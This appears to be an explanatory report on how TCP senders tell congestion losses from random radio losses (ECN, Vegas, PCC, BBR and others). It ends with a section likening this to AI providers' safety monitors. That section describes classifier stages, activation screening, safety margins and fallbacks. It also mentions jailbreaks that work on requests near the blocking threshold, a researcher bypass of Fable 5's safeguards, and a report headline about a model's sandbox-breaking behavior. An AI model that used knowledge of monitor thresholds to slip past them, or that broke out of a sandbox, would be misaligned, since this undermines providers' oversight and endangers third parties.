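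These tests measured only the harm from treating random loss as congestion. The path had no congestion, so a sender that ignored every loss signal would also have kept a large window without penalty. The receiver in the notification tests also had reliable information about which losses the radio link had caused, which a real receiver may lack.

### Marking congestion before packets are lost

Explicit congestion notification (ECN) reports congestion to the sender, while loss notification reports radio loss. Jacobson and Karels knew of a similar scheme in 1988, and the internet's standards body adopted ECN in 2001.

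An ECN sender labels its packets to show that it supports ECN. A router whose queue is growing can then mark a packet and forward it instead of dropping it. The receiver reports the mark in its acknowledgements, and the sender cuts its window as it would after a loss, at most once per round trip. Because the packet was not dropped, the sender does not have to resend it.

If every congested router marked packets in time, a loss without a mark would have to be random. Real networks don't meet that condition, for several reasons:

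- The router with the full queue may not support ECN, in which case it simply drops packets.
- A sudden burst can overflow a queue before the router has marked anything, and a full queue has to drop packets whether or not they carry the ECN label.
- The mark may have been on the packet that disappeared.
- Some network equipment erases the marks.

Suppose a connection suffers 100 congestion losses and 100 random losses, and ECN marks accompany 70 of the congestion losses and none of the random ones. Of the 130 unmarked losses, 30 (23%) come from congestion. If the congested router doesn't support ECN, every loss is unmarked and the missing marks provide no information. The ECN standard therefore requires senders to keep treating loss as congestion.

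L4S ("low latency, low loss, scalable throughput") is a successor to ECN that the IETF published in 2023. Its routers start marking packets when the wait in the queue is only about a millisecond. The sender reduces its window in proportion to the share of marked packets, so a few marks cause a small reduction and the queue stays short.

Because L4S routers mark packets so early, their queues should rarely overflow without warning. An unmarked loss is therefore stronger evidence of a random cause than it is with the older ECN, provided that the congested router supports L4S. The sender cannot be sure that it does, because even if marks arrived earlier in the connection, the congestion may since have moved to a different router. For this reason, the L4S rules still require the sender to respond to loss in a way that is safe for ordinary TCP traffic on the same path.

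### Inferring congestion from delay

A sender can also look for the cause without help from the network. Queues usually grow before they overflow, and packets in a growing queue take longer to arrive. A loss that follows rising delays therefore seems more likely to come from congestion than a loss that follows steady delays.

TCP Vegas, a version of TCP from 1994, turns this idea into a number. It compares the latest round-trip time with the shortest one it has measured and estimates how many of the connection's own packets are waiting in queues:

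queued packets = window × (1 − shortest round-trip time / latest round-trip time)

With a window of 20 packets, a shortest time of 100 milliseconds and a latest time of 110, the estimate is 1.8 packets.

In *Distinguishing Congestion Losses from Wireless Transmission Losses* (1998), Biaz and Vaidya tested whether this estimate could predict the cause of the next loss. They predicted a congestion loss if the estimate was above one packet and a radio-link loss otherwise. They also tested two other predictors, one based on whether throughput still rose when the window grew and the other on whether delay rose with the window.

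They compared each predictor with random guessing. A predictor that guesses, blaming congestion 70% of the time, will correctly identify 70% of congestion losses and 30% of random losses. A useful predictor has to do better than that.

The Vegas predictor often recognised between 50% and 80% of congestion losses, which was usually better than the coin toss, though sometimes only slightly. It generally did worse than the coin toss at recognising random losses. The other two predictors did about as well as the coin toss on both kinds of loss. The simulations covered a wide range of delays and link speeds, with queue limits of 5 to 15 packets.

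Biaz and Vaidya explain why delay is a weak clue. One connection usually contributes a small share of the traffic in a queue, so the delays it measures mostly reflect other senders' traffic. The queue must also grow slowly enough for the sender to notice, which is more likely if the queue is large. But growth in a large queue often ends without any loss, so it is a less reliable warning. In a later paper, *"De-randomizing" Congestion Losses To Improve TCP Performance over Wired-Wireless Networks*, they add that the problem is hardest when congestion is light, because congestion losses then look random too. They propose changing how routers manage their queues so that congestion losses are easier to recognise.

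TCP Veno, which Cheng Peng Fu and Soung Liew published in 2003, uses the Vegas estimate but responds more cautiously. If a loss occurs when the estimate is below three packets, Veno treats it as probably random and cuts its window by a fifth. Otherwise it halves the window. In the example above, with 1.8 packets queued, the Vegas predictor would classify the loss as congestion, and Veno would make the smaller cut.

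A wrong guess does less harm in Veno than in a sender that ignores apparently random losses, because Veno slows down either way. The benefit of a correct guess is also smaller. By the reasoning behind Reno's throughput formula, a sender that cuts its window by a fifth after every random loss is about 1.7 times as fast as one that halves it. At 1% loss and a 100-millisecond round trip, Veno would reach about 2.5 megabits per second, compared with 1.4 for Reno. Biaz and Vaidya's results suggest that Veno's test will often be wrong. Because the test has a higher threshold than their predictor, it should recognise more random losses but miss more congestion losses.

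Round-trip times also rise when acknowledgements meet a queue on the way back. TCP Santa Cruz avoids this problem by comparing how long successive packets take to travel from sender to receiver, and it uses the differences to estimate whether the queue at the slowest link is growing. Under the rule Parsa and Garcia-Luna-Aceves give in *Differentiating Congestion vs. Random Loss*, the sender attributes a loss to congestion only if the queue has grown over two consecutive intervals, each about as long as it takes to send and acknowledge one window of data. After any other loss, the sender resends the packet and keeps its window the same size.

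In a 60-second simulation in which the radio link lost one packet in 125, TCP Santa Cruz never halved its window. It timed out once, because the link also lost a retransmitted packet. Packets took about half as long to arrive as with Reno because TCP Santa Cruz kept the queue short. Its throughput was also higher than Reno's at every error rate tested, up to one loss in 12.5 packets. All the losses in these simulations were random, so the paper doesn't report how often the method mistakes congestion losses for random ones. It leaves the case in which both occur together to future work.

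### Inferring the cause from packet spacing

Unlike the sender, the receiver observes exactly when packets arrive. After their negative result, Biaz and Vaidya proposed a rule based on the gaps between arrivals, in *Discriminating Congestion Losses from Wireless Losses using Inter-Arrival Times at the Receiver*.

Suppose the last link is a radio link that takes 8 milliseconds to transmit a packet, with packets queued in front of it. If packet 2 is damaged on the radio link, it still occupies the link for 8 milliseconds, so packets 1 and 3 arrive 16 milliseconds apart. If a router drops packet 2 before it reaches the radio link, packet 3 can follow directly behind packet 1 and arrive 8 milliseconds later. A 16-millisecond gap therefore shows that packet 2 reached the radio link.

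The general rule uses T, the shortest gap between arrivals so far, and n, the number of missing packets. The receiver attributes the loss to the radio link if the gap is at least (n + 1)T and less than (n + 2)T. In the example, that range is 16 to 24 milliseconds. The receiver treats any other gap as a sign of congestion. Biaz and Vaidya chose a narrow range because mistaking congestion for random loss can harm other users of the network.

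The rule works only if the radio link is both the last link and the slowest one. If a wired link is slower, packets no longer queue at the base station, and the gaps reflect the wired link. In that case, when congestion was light, the rule misclassified most congestion losses as random.

Biaz and Vaidya also calculated how much a sender could gain from knowing the cause of every loss. According to the throughput formula, a sender that ignores random losses is faster than Reno by a factor of √(1 + random loss rate / congestion loss rate). The gain is 41% if congestion and random loss each destroy 1% of packets, but only 10% if congestion destroys 5% and random loss 1%. The gains were smaller in their simulations, and under heavy congestion even perfect knowledge of the cause made no significant difference. Knowing the cause helps most when congestion is rare, as on the idle link in the previous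 section.

*End-to-End Differentiation of Congestion and Wireless Losses* (Cen, Cosman and Voelker, 2003) tests the spacing rule alongside two rules based on one-way delay, Spike and ZigZag. Spike classifies a loss as congestion when delay has risen well above its minimum. ZigZag compares the delay with its recent average and requires a higher delay to classify a longer run of losses as congestion. The simulations used a video protocol that adjusts its sending rate much as TCP does.

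The table gives the misclassification rates from an earlier round of these simulations, in which a single connection used the network and the radio link lost about 8% of packets. "Random as congestion" is the share of random losses that the rule classified as congestion, and "congestion as random" is the share of congestion losses that it classified as random.

| Rule and radio link speed | Random as congestion | Congestion as random | Share of link speed used |
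|---|---|---|---|
| Packet spacing, 150 kbit/s | 6.3% | 0% | 98% |
| Spike, 150 kbit/s | 58% | 1.2% | 98.5% |
| ZigZag, 150 kbit/s | 65% | 0.7% | 97% |
| Packet spacing, 800 kbit/s | 2.6% | 0% | 95% |
| Spike, 800 kbit/s | 27% | 8.8% | 98% |
| ZigZag, 800 kbit/s | 60% | 0% | 50% |

Without any rule, the same video protocol used 83% of the slower link and 34% of the faster one.

A high misclassification rate did not always slow the connection. Spike misread more than half of the random losses on the slower link as congestion and still used nearly all of the link's capacity. Cen and colleagues explain that Spike makes this mistake when the queue at the radio link is at least a third full, and those waiting packets keep the link busy after the sender slows down. ZigZag can make the same mistake when the queue is nearly empty. On the faster link, which needs a larger window, ZigZag left half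 the capacity unused.

The spacing rule's low error rates depended on having no competing traffic. When several connections shared one radio link, their packets mixed in the queue, and the gaps between packets no longer showed why a packet was lost. The rule then classified essentially all random losses as congestion, so it was no better than having no rule. When each connection had its own radio link but shared a congested wired link, the rule classified many congestion losses as random. The senders therefore failed to slow down and lost 7% to 12% of their packets to congestion.

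None of the basic rules performed well in every setting, so Cen and colleagues built a hybrid that uses the gaps between packets to estimate whether the radio link is shared, then applies the rule suited to that case. The hybrid equalled or beat the best single rule in most of their simulations. But they chose its thresholds with the two simulated network layouts in mind, so its performance on other layouts is less certain.

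### Slowing down first and undoing it later

A sender can also respond to an apparent loss immediately and look for evidence afterwards. This works when the packet was never lost. The most important case is the spurious timeout, in which the timer expires because the packet or its acknowledgement is late.

In this example, a sender following the classic rules has a normal round-trip time of 100 milliseconds, a retransmission timer of one second, and a window of 10 packets. A handoff delays the packets for 1.5 seconds without losing any.

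| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The sender transmits packets 1 to 10. The base station holds them during the handoff. |
| 1.0 s | The timer expires. The sender sets its slow start threshold to 5 packets and its window to 1, resends packet 1 and doubles the timer. |
| 1.5 s | The base station delivers the original ten packets, followed by the second copy of packet 1. |
| Shortly afterwards | The acknowledgement for the original packet 1 reaches the sender, which takes it as a response to the copy. Its window grows to 2, and it resends packets 2 and 3. |
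| The next four acknowledgements | The sender resends packets 4 to 10, all of which have already arrived. |
| About one round trip later | The unnecessary copies reach the receiver and produce duplicate acknowledgements, which some senders can mistake for another loss. |

The sender has transmitted all ten packets twice and cut its window unnecessarily. The window takes about five round trips to grow from 5 packets back to 10. With a window of 100 packets, recovery would take about 50 round trips, or five seconds.

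The sender cannot tell from an ordinary acknowledgement which copy of packet 1 produced it. The Eifel algorithm, which Reiner Ludwig and Randy Katz proposed in 2000, solves this problem with timestamps. The sender writes the current time into each packet, and the receiver copies that time into its acknowledgement. In the example, the sender resent packet 1 at 1.0 seconds, but the first acknowledgement carries the time 0 seconds, so the original must have arrived. The sender restores its old window and continues with packet 11, having resent only one packet unnecessarily. Eifel works only if both computers use timestamps, which add a few bytes to every packet.

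F-RTO, short for "forward retransmission timeout recovery", needs no timestamps. After the timeout, the sender resends packet 1 as usual. When the first acknowledgement arrives, it transmits two new packets, 11 and 12, instead of resending packets 2 and 3. If the next acknowledgement confirms packet 2, which the sender has transmitted only once, the original must have arrived and the timeout was spurious. If it is a duplicate, the sender treats packets as missing and returns to normal recovery. F-RTO can't run this test if the sender has no new data or if the receiver's limit prevents it from sending more.

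Duplicate selective acknowledgements provide evidence later, after the sender has already sent unnecessary copies. When a receiver gets data it already has, it reports the duplicate in its next acknowledgement. Once the sender has such a report for every packet it resent, it can conclude that none of the originals was lost and restore its window. However, the network may lose a report, or duplicate a packet itself and so cause a misleading report.

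The sender can also use these reports to detect mistakes that did not involve a timeout. When a base station's local repair delivers packet 5 late, the sender may already have resent it and halved its window. The receiver then reports that it has two copies, and the sender can undo the cut. Undoing such cuts complements local repair by correcting some of the mistakes that the repair's delays cause.

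All three methods detect a packet that arrived after the sender had treated it as lost, but they do not show why a packet was actually lost. If interference destroys packet 1 and nothing repairs the damage locally, the receiver needs the retransmitted copy. Its acknowledgement then carries the retransmission's timestamp, and it has no duplicate to report. The sender gets the same evidence when a full queue drops the packet.

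A late packet does not rule out congestion either. Many of the timeouts in 1986 were also technically spurious, because the packets were late rather than lost, but the network was congested and the senders needed to slow down.

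## What happens when a sender stops treating loss as congestion

A sender that doesn't slow down after a loss keeps its speed through radio interference, but it may also keep its speed while a queue overflows. It then makes the opposite error and treats real congestion as noise. PCC and BBR, two designs that set the sending rate from measured performance instead of cutting it after individual losses, show both the benefit and the risk.

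### PCC's case against fixed responses

Dong, Li and colleagues (2014), in *PCC*, argue that TCP's basic flaw is that it ties each packet event to a fixed response. A loss always triggers the same cut in sending rate, although the best response depends on the cause. They give four possible causes of a single loss.

| Cause of the loss | Better response |
|---|---|
| The sender itself causes most of the congestion | Slow down |
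| An unlucky burst overflows a small buffer on a link with capacity to spare | Slow down a little |
| A faster connection causes the congestion | Keep the same rate and let the other sender slow down |
| The loss is random | Keep the same rate or increase it |

Halving the sending rate after a loss is appropriate only when congestion caused the loss. More elaborate rules can fail in the same way. TCP Illinois uses delay as well as loss, yet with 0.7% random loss it reached less than a tenth of PCC's speed.

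PCC, short for Performance-oriented Congestion Control, chooses a sending rate without trying to identify the cause of packet loss. It tries slightly different rates for about two round trips each and moves towards the one that scores higher. In a simplified version, the score is the rate at which data arrives minus the rate at which it is lost, both in megabits per second. The table compares two rates in two situations.

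| Situation | Score at 100 Mbit/s | Score at 105 Mbit/s | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% random loss, plenty of spare capacity | 99 − 1 = 98 | 103.95 − 1.05 = 102.9 | Speed up |
| The link carries at most 100 Mbit/s, no random loss | 100 − 0 = 100 | 100 − 5 = 95 | Slow down |

Chance can distort a single comparison, for example if another connection starts during one of the trials. PCC therefore runs four trials in random order, two at the higher rate and two at the lower. It changes its rate only if the same rate performs better in both comparisons. Otherwise it keeps its current rate and repeats the trials with a larger difference between the two test rates.

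On a 100-megabit test link with a 30-millisecond round trip, CUBIC was ten times slower than PCC at 0.1% random loss and 37 times slower at 2%. Dong and colleagues also ran both on 510 internet paths, where PCC's median throughput was 5.5 times CUBIC's. They doubt that PCC gained this much by crowding out other traffic, partly because its advantage was even larger in a smaller test that avoided busy receivers. Their direct test of harm to ordinary TCP was lenient, since it compared one PCC connection with a bundle of ten TCP connections and found that the PCC connection was generally less harmful.

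PCC still needs a limit on loss. With the simple score, many competing senders would each gain by sending faster, until about half of all packets were lost. Dong and colleagues therefore made the score drop sharply once loss exceeds about 5%. This protects the network, but on links with random loss above that level, PCC again slows down as if the loss were congestion. At 6% random loss, it fell to 3% of the achievable throughput.

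A sender using a score more tolerant of loss reached 97% of the achievable throughput even when the link lost half the packets. Dong and colleagues propose this score only for networks whose routers give each connection its own share of the link, because there a sender ignoring loss can't take capacity from others.

### How BBR sets its speed

Google published BBR in 2016. The name stands for "Bottleneck Bandwidth and Round-trip propagation time", the two properties of the path that the sender estimates. Ware, Mukerjee and colleagues, in *Modeling BBR's Interactions with Loss-Based Congestion Control*, describe how the first version, BBRv1, works. On a 10-megabit link with a 40-millisecond round trip and no other traffic, it takes these steps:

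1. The sender increases its rate rapidly until data stops arriving any faster, then slows down briefly so that the queue it has built can drain.
2. It takes the highest recent delivery rate, 10 megabits per second, as the path's bandwidth, and the shortest recent round-trip time, 40 milliseconds, as the delay without a queue. Multiplying them gives the bandwidth-delay product, 50,000 bytes or about 33 full-sized packets.
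3. It spaces its packets to match the bandwidth estimate, sending one every 1.2 milliseconds.
4. In one round trip out of eight, it sends 25% faster. If data also arrives faster, it raises its bandwidth estimate. In the next round trip it sends 25% slower to drain any queue that the test created.
5. If ten seconds pass without a shorter round-trip time, it reduces the data in transit to four packets for at least 200 milliseconds. This removes its own packets from the queue so that it can measure the delay again.

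As a safeguard, BBRv1 also limits unacknowledged data to twice the bandwidth-delay product, or about 67 packets here.

The sender doesn't slow down in response to a single loss at any of these steps. If interference destroys 1% of packets, the measured delivery rate falls by about 1%, and the next test, which sends 25% faster, more than makes up for it. In principle this works up to 20% random loss, because 1.25 × 0.8 = 1. Beyond that point, even the faster test delivers less than the previous estimate, and the estimate shrinks with each cycle.

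### BBR's gains over CUBIC

Google measured BBR's throughput at 2 to 25 times CUBIC's on B4, the private network between its data centres. Most losses there came from short bursts that overflowed small buffers, the second case in Dong and colleagues' list, so BBR's advantage extends beyond radio links.

*Small Language Model-based Control for BBR over Low Earth Orbit Satellite Internet* (2026) reports that BBR was significantly faster than CUBIC over Starlink, as in the Melbourne experiments by De Silva and colleagues. Round-trip times were similar, but BBR had many more retransmissions.

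On a lossy link, a sender that transmits ten times as many packets will lose ten times as many, so some extra retransmissions are unavoidable. Comparing retransmissions per gigabyte is fairer. De Silva and colleagues found that this rate was highest for BBRv1, PCC and LeoCC, an algorithm designed for low-orbit satellites. BBRv3 had a lower rate than these three.

The gain is small when something other than loss limits the speed. *A First Look at Starlink Maritime on Cruise Ships* (2026) measured median download speeds on one ship of 7.84 megabits per second with BBR and 6.83 with CUBIC. Uploads were nearly equal, at 4.50 and 4.56. The ship's router apparently capped each passenger's speed according to the Wi-Fi plan they had bought.

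### How BBRv1 harmed other connections

When BBRv1 tests a higher rate on a full 10-megabit link, it sends 12.5 megabits per second for 40 milliseconds, about eight packets more than the link can carry in that time. If the buffer has no room for them, the router drops packets, possibly including those of other connections. A CUBIC sender that loses a packet slows down, while the BBRv1 sender that caused the overflow carries on.

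Hock and colleagues documented this effect in 2017. According to Ware and colleagues, the bursts of loss could leave CUBIC and Reno connections with almost no bandwidth. Google acknowledged the problem in *BBR v2* (Cardwell, Cheng and colleagues, 2019), a presentation on the next version. It lists high packet loss when the queue holds less than 1.5 times the bandwidth-delay product, and low throughput for Reno and CUBIC connections that share a link with large BBR transfers.

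The problem persisted with large buffers. Ware and colleagues ran one BBRv1 connection against 16 CUBIC connections on a 10-megabit-per-second link whose queue could hold 32 times the bandwidth-delay product. BBRv1 took about 40% of the link, or 4 megabits per second, when an equal share would have been 0.59. The CUBIC connections averaged about 0.38 each, 36% less than an equal share.

Each of BBRv1's tests pushed extra data into a full queue and caused losses. The CUBIC senders slowed down, so BBRv1 measured a higher delivery rate and raised its bandwidth estimate. This continued until BBRv1 reached its limit on unacknowledged data.

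Ware and colleagues derive where that happens. Let p be the CUBIC connections' combined share of the link, c the link's capacity and q the size of the queue. They assume the queue is full and much larger than the bandwidth-delay product.

- BBRv1's bandwidth estimate is (1 − p)c, the capacity the others leave.
- When BBRv1 drains its own packets to measure the delay, the others' packets stay in the queue. The shortest round-trip time it can measure is therefore about pq/c.
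- Its limit is twice the product of these estimates, or 2p(1 − p)q.
- It has (1 − p)q packets in the queue, so it reaches the limit when 2p(1 − p)q = (1 − p)q, which gives p = ½.

BBRv1 thus takes half the link's bandwidth whether it competes with one CUBIC connection or 16. It pauses to measure the delay, which reduces its share to about 40% because a queue that large takes more than a second to drain. When Ware and colleagues doubled BBRv1's limit on data in flight, its share rose towards 75%, as the same calculation predicts. Their full model predicted BBRv1's throughput against CUBIC with a median error of 5%.

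The derivation also helps explain why early results looked harmless. An early Google presentation showed BBRv1 competing with a single CUBIC connection, where a 40% share is less than an equal split. BBRv1 could also take minutes to reach its final share, so short tests underestimated that share. By 2019, BBRv1 was the default for YouTube, which accounted for about 11% of US internet traffic.

### How later versions brought loss back

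BBRv2 (2019) and BBRv3 (2023) again use loss to limit how much they send. *BBR Congestion Control* (Cardwell, Swett and Beshay, 2026) specifies two such limits for BBRv3.

The sender sets its long-term limit by testing a higher rate. During a test, it tolerates losing up to 2% of its packets in a round trip. If it loses more, it records the amount of data it had in transit as the most the path can hold, and later tries to leave 15% of that amount free for other traffic.

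The short-term limit applies between tests. Any loss can lower it by up to 30% per round trip, towards the network's current delivery rate. According to the specification, this is because any loss might indicate lasting congestion. Before the next test, the sender discards this limit and checks whether the capacity is still there.

De Silva and colleagues give the time between tests as 62 round trips or two to three seconds, whichever is shorter. An unnecessary short-term cut should therefore last no more than about three seconds, compared with 9.5 seconds for CUBIC in the earlier 100-megabit example. Unlike the Eifel algorithm and F-RTO, BBRv3's method also works when interference actually destroyed the packet.

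When a connection starts, BBRv3 requires more evidence before treating loss as congestion. With selective acknowledgements, losses end the initial fast growth only if the sender has been repairing losses for a full round trip, has lost more than 2% of its packets in one round trip, and has at least six separate gaps in the data. One burst of interference is unlikely to meet all three conditions. But on a link that constantly loses 3% of packets at random, the loss rate would keep exceeding the 2% threshold in BBRv3's later tests, and it would again treat interference as congestion.

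### Recent tests of BBRv3

Treating loss as a congestion signal again has made BBR less aggressive, but the results vary with the network. De Silva and colleagues ran nine algorithms at once over the same Starlink terminal. BBRv3's median download speeds ranged from 10 megabits per second (Tokyo) to 63 (Sydney), and were generally higher than CUBIC's and lower than BBRv1's. BBRv3 also retransmitted far less per gigabyte than BBRv1. But its median upload speed to São Paulo and London was close to zero.

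*TCP BBR Performance over Wi-Fi 6* (2025) compared all three versions of BBR against CUBIC on the same wireless network. BBRv1 often exceeded 7.5 megabits per second while CUBIC stayed below 5. BBRv2 sometimes fell below 2 because it slowed down after Wi-Fi losses unrelated to congestion. With BBRv3, the two connections alternated, one rising towards 7.5 megabits per second while the other dropped to 2 or 3.

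*A Control-Theoretic Perspective on BBR/CUBIC Congestion-Control Competition* (2025) describes a mechanism that can produce such swings. If CUBIC has many packets in the queue when BBR measures the delay, BBR's estimate is too high. BBR then raises its limit on data in transit and causes losses that shrink CUBIC's window. At the next measurement the queue is shorter, so BBR's estimate falls and CUBIC can recover.

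BBRv3's share also depends on buffer size. In *BBR's Sharing Behavior with CUBIC and Reno* (2025), BBRv3 took close to an equal share when buffers were small, more than BBRv2 but less than BBRv1. With large buffers, it got less than an equal share. The paper cites another experiment that found BBRv3 less fair than BBRv1 with a buffer of one bandwidth-delay product, and suggests that such conflicts come from differences in network conditions and methods.

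Routers can reduce the conflict between algorithms. Shrestha, Kua and Pokhrel (2025) found in *Understanding BBRv3 Performance in AQM-Enabled WiFi Networks* that BBRv3 and CUBIC shared a Wi-Fi link more fairly when the router managed its queues, especially with FQ-CoDel, which separates the packets of different connections.

BBRv3 is still changing. The IETF's *Congestion Control Working Group (ccwg)* page lists a July 2026 revision of the specification as a working draft.

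### Who pays for each error

A sender that mistakes random loss for congestion slows its own transfer. The user can notice the delay, and the sender can detect the mistake by trying a higher rate. If the sender instead mistakes congestion for random loss, much of the harm falls on other people's connections, and its own transfer may even speed up. In Ware and colleagues' experiment, BBRv1 caused losses that made the CUBIC senders back off, and its own measurements then improved because its data arrived faster. A sender that judges its rate only by its own throughput can't detect this error. PCC and BBRv3 therefore both limit the loss they will tolerate, even though the limit slows them unnecessarily on some bad radio links.

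## How an alarm becomes an automatic AI safety response

AI providers accept a trade-off similar to the one in PCC and BBRv3. The victims of a missed attack are mostly people outside the conversation, so providers make their monitors sensitive enough that they also stop some harmless requests. How much a false alarm affects the user depends on what the service does next and how the user regains normal service. Providers changed the rules for both several times during 2026, so the date of each rule matters.

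### From a request to an alarm

OpenAI and Anthropic both use several layers of protection. They train their models to refuse some requests. Separate classifiers check requests and answers during the conversation, and slower systems search past activity for patterns of misuse. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that examine activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text.

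A provider can save time by screening everything quickly and checking carefully only what looks suspicious. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, SC Media reported that the model's safeguards worked in two stages. The first screened activations for signs of misuse, and a classifier then made the final decision on anything flagged. This reduces false alarms because both stages have to flag the same activity, but the second stage can't catch an attack that the first one missed.

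Some alarms go to a human reviewer and don't interrupt the user. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic has Claude assess each conversation just after it responds. Claude reports whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, whether Claude refused, and how urgently a person should review the conversation. With Fable 5, this method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, at a false positive rate of 1%. It flagged 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, so they would not reveal a mistake that Claude and the classifier both make.

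### OpenAI's API: losing access for a week

Other companies' software uses OpenAI's models through its API. The API's cybersecurity rules are undated, but they cover GPT-6 Cyber, so the current version probably dates from September 2026 or later.

Once suspicious activity exceeds certain thresholds and OpenAI suspends a customer's access, the customer's requests return an error with the code "cyber_policy". OpenAI doesn't give the thresholds. This makes it harder for attackers to stay just below them, but a legitimate security company also can't tell how close it is to losing access.

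A suspension seems to last seven days unless OpenAI lifts it early. The only indication of its length is in the appeal instructions, where OpenAI asks customers to contact support if they think the limit is a mistake and need access back "before the 7-day period ends".

A single API customer may have thousands of users. Suppose a company runs a coding assistant for 5,000 people and sends all their requests through one OpenAI organisation account. If one user tries to use the assistant to attack a website, OpenAI receives suspicious requests from the company but can't tell who wrote them, so it can stop that person only by cutting off everyone.

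The company can avoid this by sending a safety identifier, a label unique to each end user, with its requests. OpenAI can then suspend one user and leave the other 4,999 alone. OpenAI mentions human review and warnings as steps before suspending a single user, but mentions neither for suspending a whole organisation.

Some customers have a zero data retention agreement, under which OpenAI doesn't keep their requests. For them, OpenAI also blocks individual suspicious requests, probably because it can't review the traffic later. These blocks can arrive halfway through an answer. They use the same error code as a suspension of access, so a customer's software can't tell the two apart from the code alone.

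### Codex: from a weaker model to an extra check

OpenAI applies different safeguards in Codex. The first version, which accompanied GPT-5.3-Codex in early 2026, was a fallback to GPT-5.2, a model less capable in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (5 February 2026) described GPT-5.3-Codex as the company's strongest reasoning model for cybersecurity.

OpenAI first applied these checks to whole accounts, but planned to apply them to individual requests in most cases. An account-level response can affect later requests unrelated to the alarm. Users could get GPT-5.3-Codex back by verifying their identity through an access programme. They could see in the request logs which model had answered, but at first only a test version of the command-line program displayed a notice of the switch. This fits the complaint on Hacker News, whose author discovered the switch in the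 logs.

By the summer of 2026, when OpenAI was introducing GPT-5.6, it had changed the response, according to an undated help article from that period. After an alarm, OpenAI held back the answer while a further automated check ran. If the check cleared the answer, it continued as normal. Otherwise the user got a message that the content could not be shown. A user who didn't want to wait could retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model, but this control would not switch models without telling the user. A false alarm that the further check corrected therefore only delayed the user, whereas under the February rule the user had lost access to the better model.

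After many recent cybersecurity or biology requests that looked risky, OpenAI could also apply the extra checks to every request from the account to the two stronger GPT-5.6 models, whatever the subject. This period had no fixed length, and new activity that looked risky extended it, so someone who does legitimate security work every day could presumably remain under extra checks indefinitely. OpenAI states that a notice does not by itself mean it has found a policy violation.

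An earlier alarm can also affect how GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, answers a user. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. Two people can therefore send the same request and get different answers because OpenAI has flagged one of them.

### Anthropic's four categories of cybersecurity request

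Shortly after it restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July 2026, Anthropic published more detail about what its classifiers should stop, dividing cybersecurity requests into four categories. In the table, an exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw, and a penetration test is an attack on a system to find its weaknesses, normally with the owner's permission.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment by Fable 5's classifiers, July 2026 |
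|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems, evading antivirus software | Block all of it |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block it until Anthropic can better limit access to people it trusts |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
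| Benign use | Secure coding, fixing simple or known flaws, debugging, analysing how malware works | Allow it, although the safety margin may cause some false positives |

The categories sort requests by what someone could do with the answer, not by the user's intent. For high-risk dual use, Anthropic explains that legitimate and harmful requests differ in who is doing the work and with what authorisation. A request to break into a test server can read the same whether or not the owner gave permission. Defenders regularly use even some prohibited techniques, such as evading antivirus software, but Anthropic blocks these because attackers benefit from them far more.

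The boundary between the two dual-use categories also moves as other models improve. Anthropic wanted to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models couldn't find, but let it find easier ones. A request to find a given flaw can therefore change from high-risk to low-risk even if the request and the user stay the same.

### The safety margin

The product engineer's one-line repair, described in the background, would count as benign use under this list, but the classifiers could still block it because of the safety margin. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (30 June 2026) explains that a request has to look very clearly safe to get through.

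Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100 for danger, and most harmful requests score above 60. A provider that blocks everything above 60 will miss the harmful requests that score 45 or 50. If it lowers the threshold to 30, it catches those too, but it also blocks an engineer's request to check code for flaws, which scores 40. The engineer's request is no more dangerous than before, and the provider has learned nothing new about the engineer.

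The provider chooses to block requests inside the margin so that it misses fewer attacks. It expects most of the people it blocks there to be harmless, but it can't pick out the few who are not, so a block there is not a finding that the user is malicious.

The margin also limits the damage from jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Many jailbreaks work only on requests slightly past the point where the classifiers start blocking. If the margin is wide, those requests are probably harmless, and an attacker needs a stronger jailbreak to get answers to dangerous ones.

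Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It soon tightened the classifiers further, after Amazon researchers bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. Anthropic considered the bypass minor because several less capable models found the same flaws in its tests, but it still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

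By September 2026 Anthropic had relaxed the rules. According to its *Made with Fable 5.1*, the new model is allowed to find software vulnerabilities, but requests for penetration testing, writing exploits and searching compiled programs for flaws still go to the company's Opus models. Anthropic expected the cybersecurity safeguards to interrupt Claude Code users about 60% less often per session. That figure doesn't measure accuracy alone, because blocks also fall when a provider permits something it used to block on purpose.

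In November, Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests. Anthropic considers Fable 5.2's safeguards as strong as the previous model's.

### After a Fable fallback

Anthropic's current help article on model switching covers Fable 5.2, so it probably dates from November 2026 or later. When an alarm goes off in the apps, Anthropic sends offensive cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, and requests about biology, chemistry or the development of advanced language models to Opus 5. It blocks outright any attempt to extract the model's reasoning. Users get a notice of each switch, and a label shows which model answered.

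Because the checks cover the whole conversation, a user who switches back to Fable may trigger another fallback if the original request is still there. Editing that request often helps. Users can also turn off automatic switching. A blocked request then pauses the conversation until they rewrite the request or choose a weaker model.

On Anthropic's API, developers have to set up the fallback. Until they do, a blocked request returns a success code and a separate field with the reason it stopped. A program that checks only for error codes could mistake the block for a finished answer.

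Anthropic's billing rules give a rough indication of how the classifiers compare. When a classifier blocks a request before the answer starts, Anthropic charges for it if the category is biology, language-model development or attempts to extract reasoning, but not if it is cybersecurity. The charges are meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards. As of September 2026, the categories it charges for had the lowest false positive rates, which implies that the cybersecurity classifiers blocked a larger share of harmless requests.

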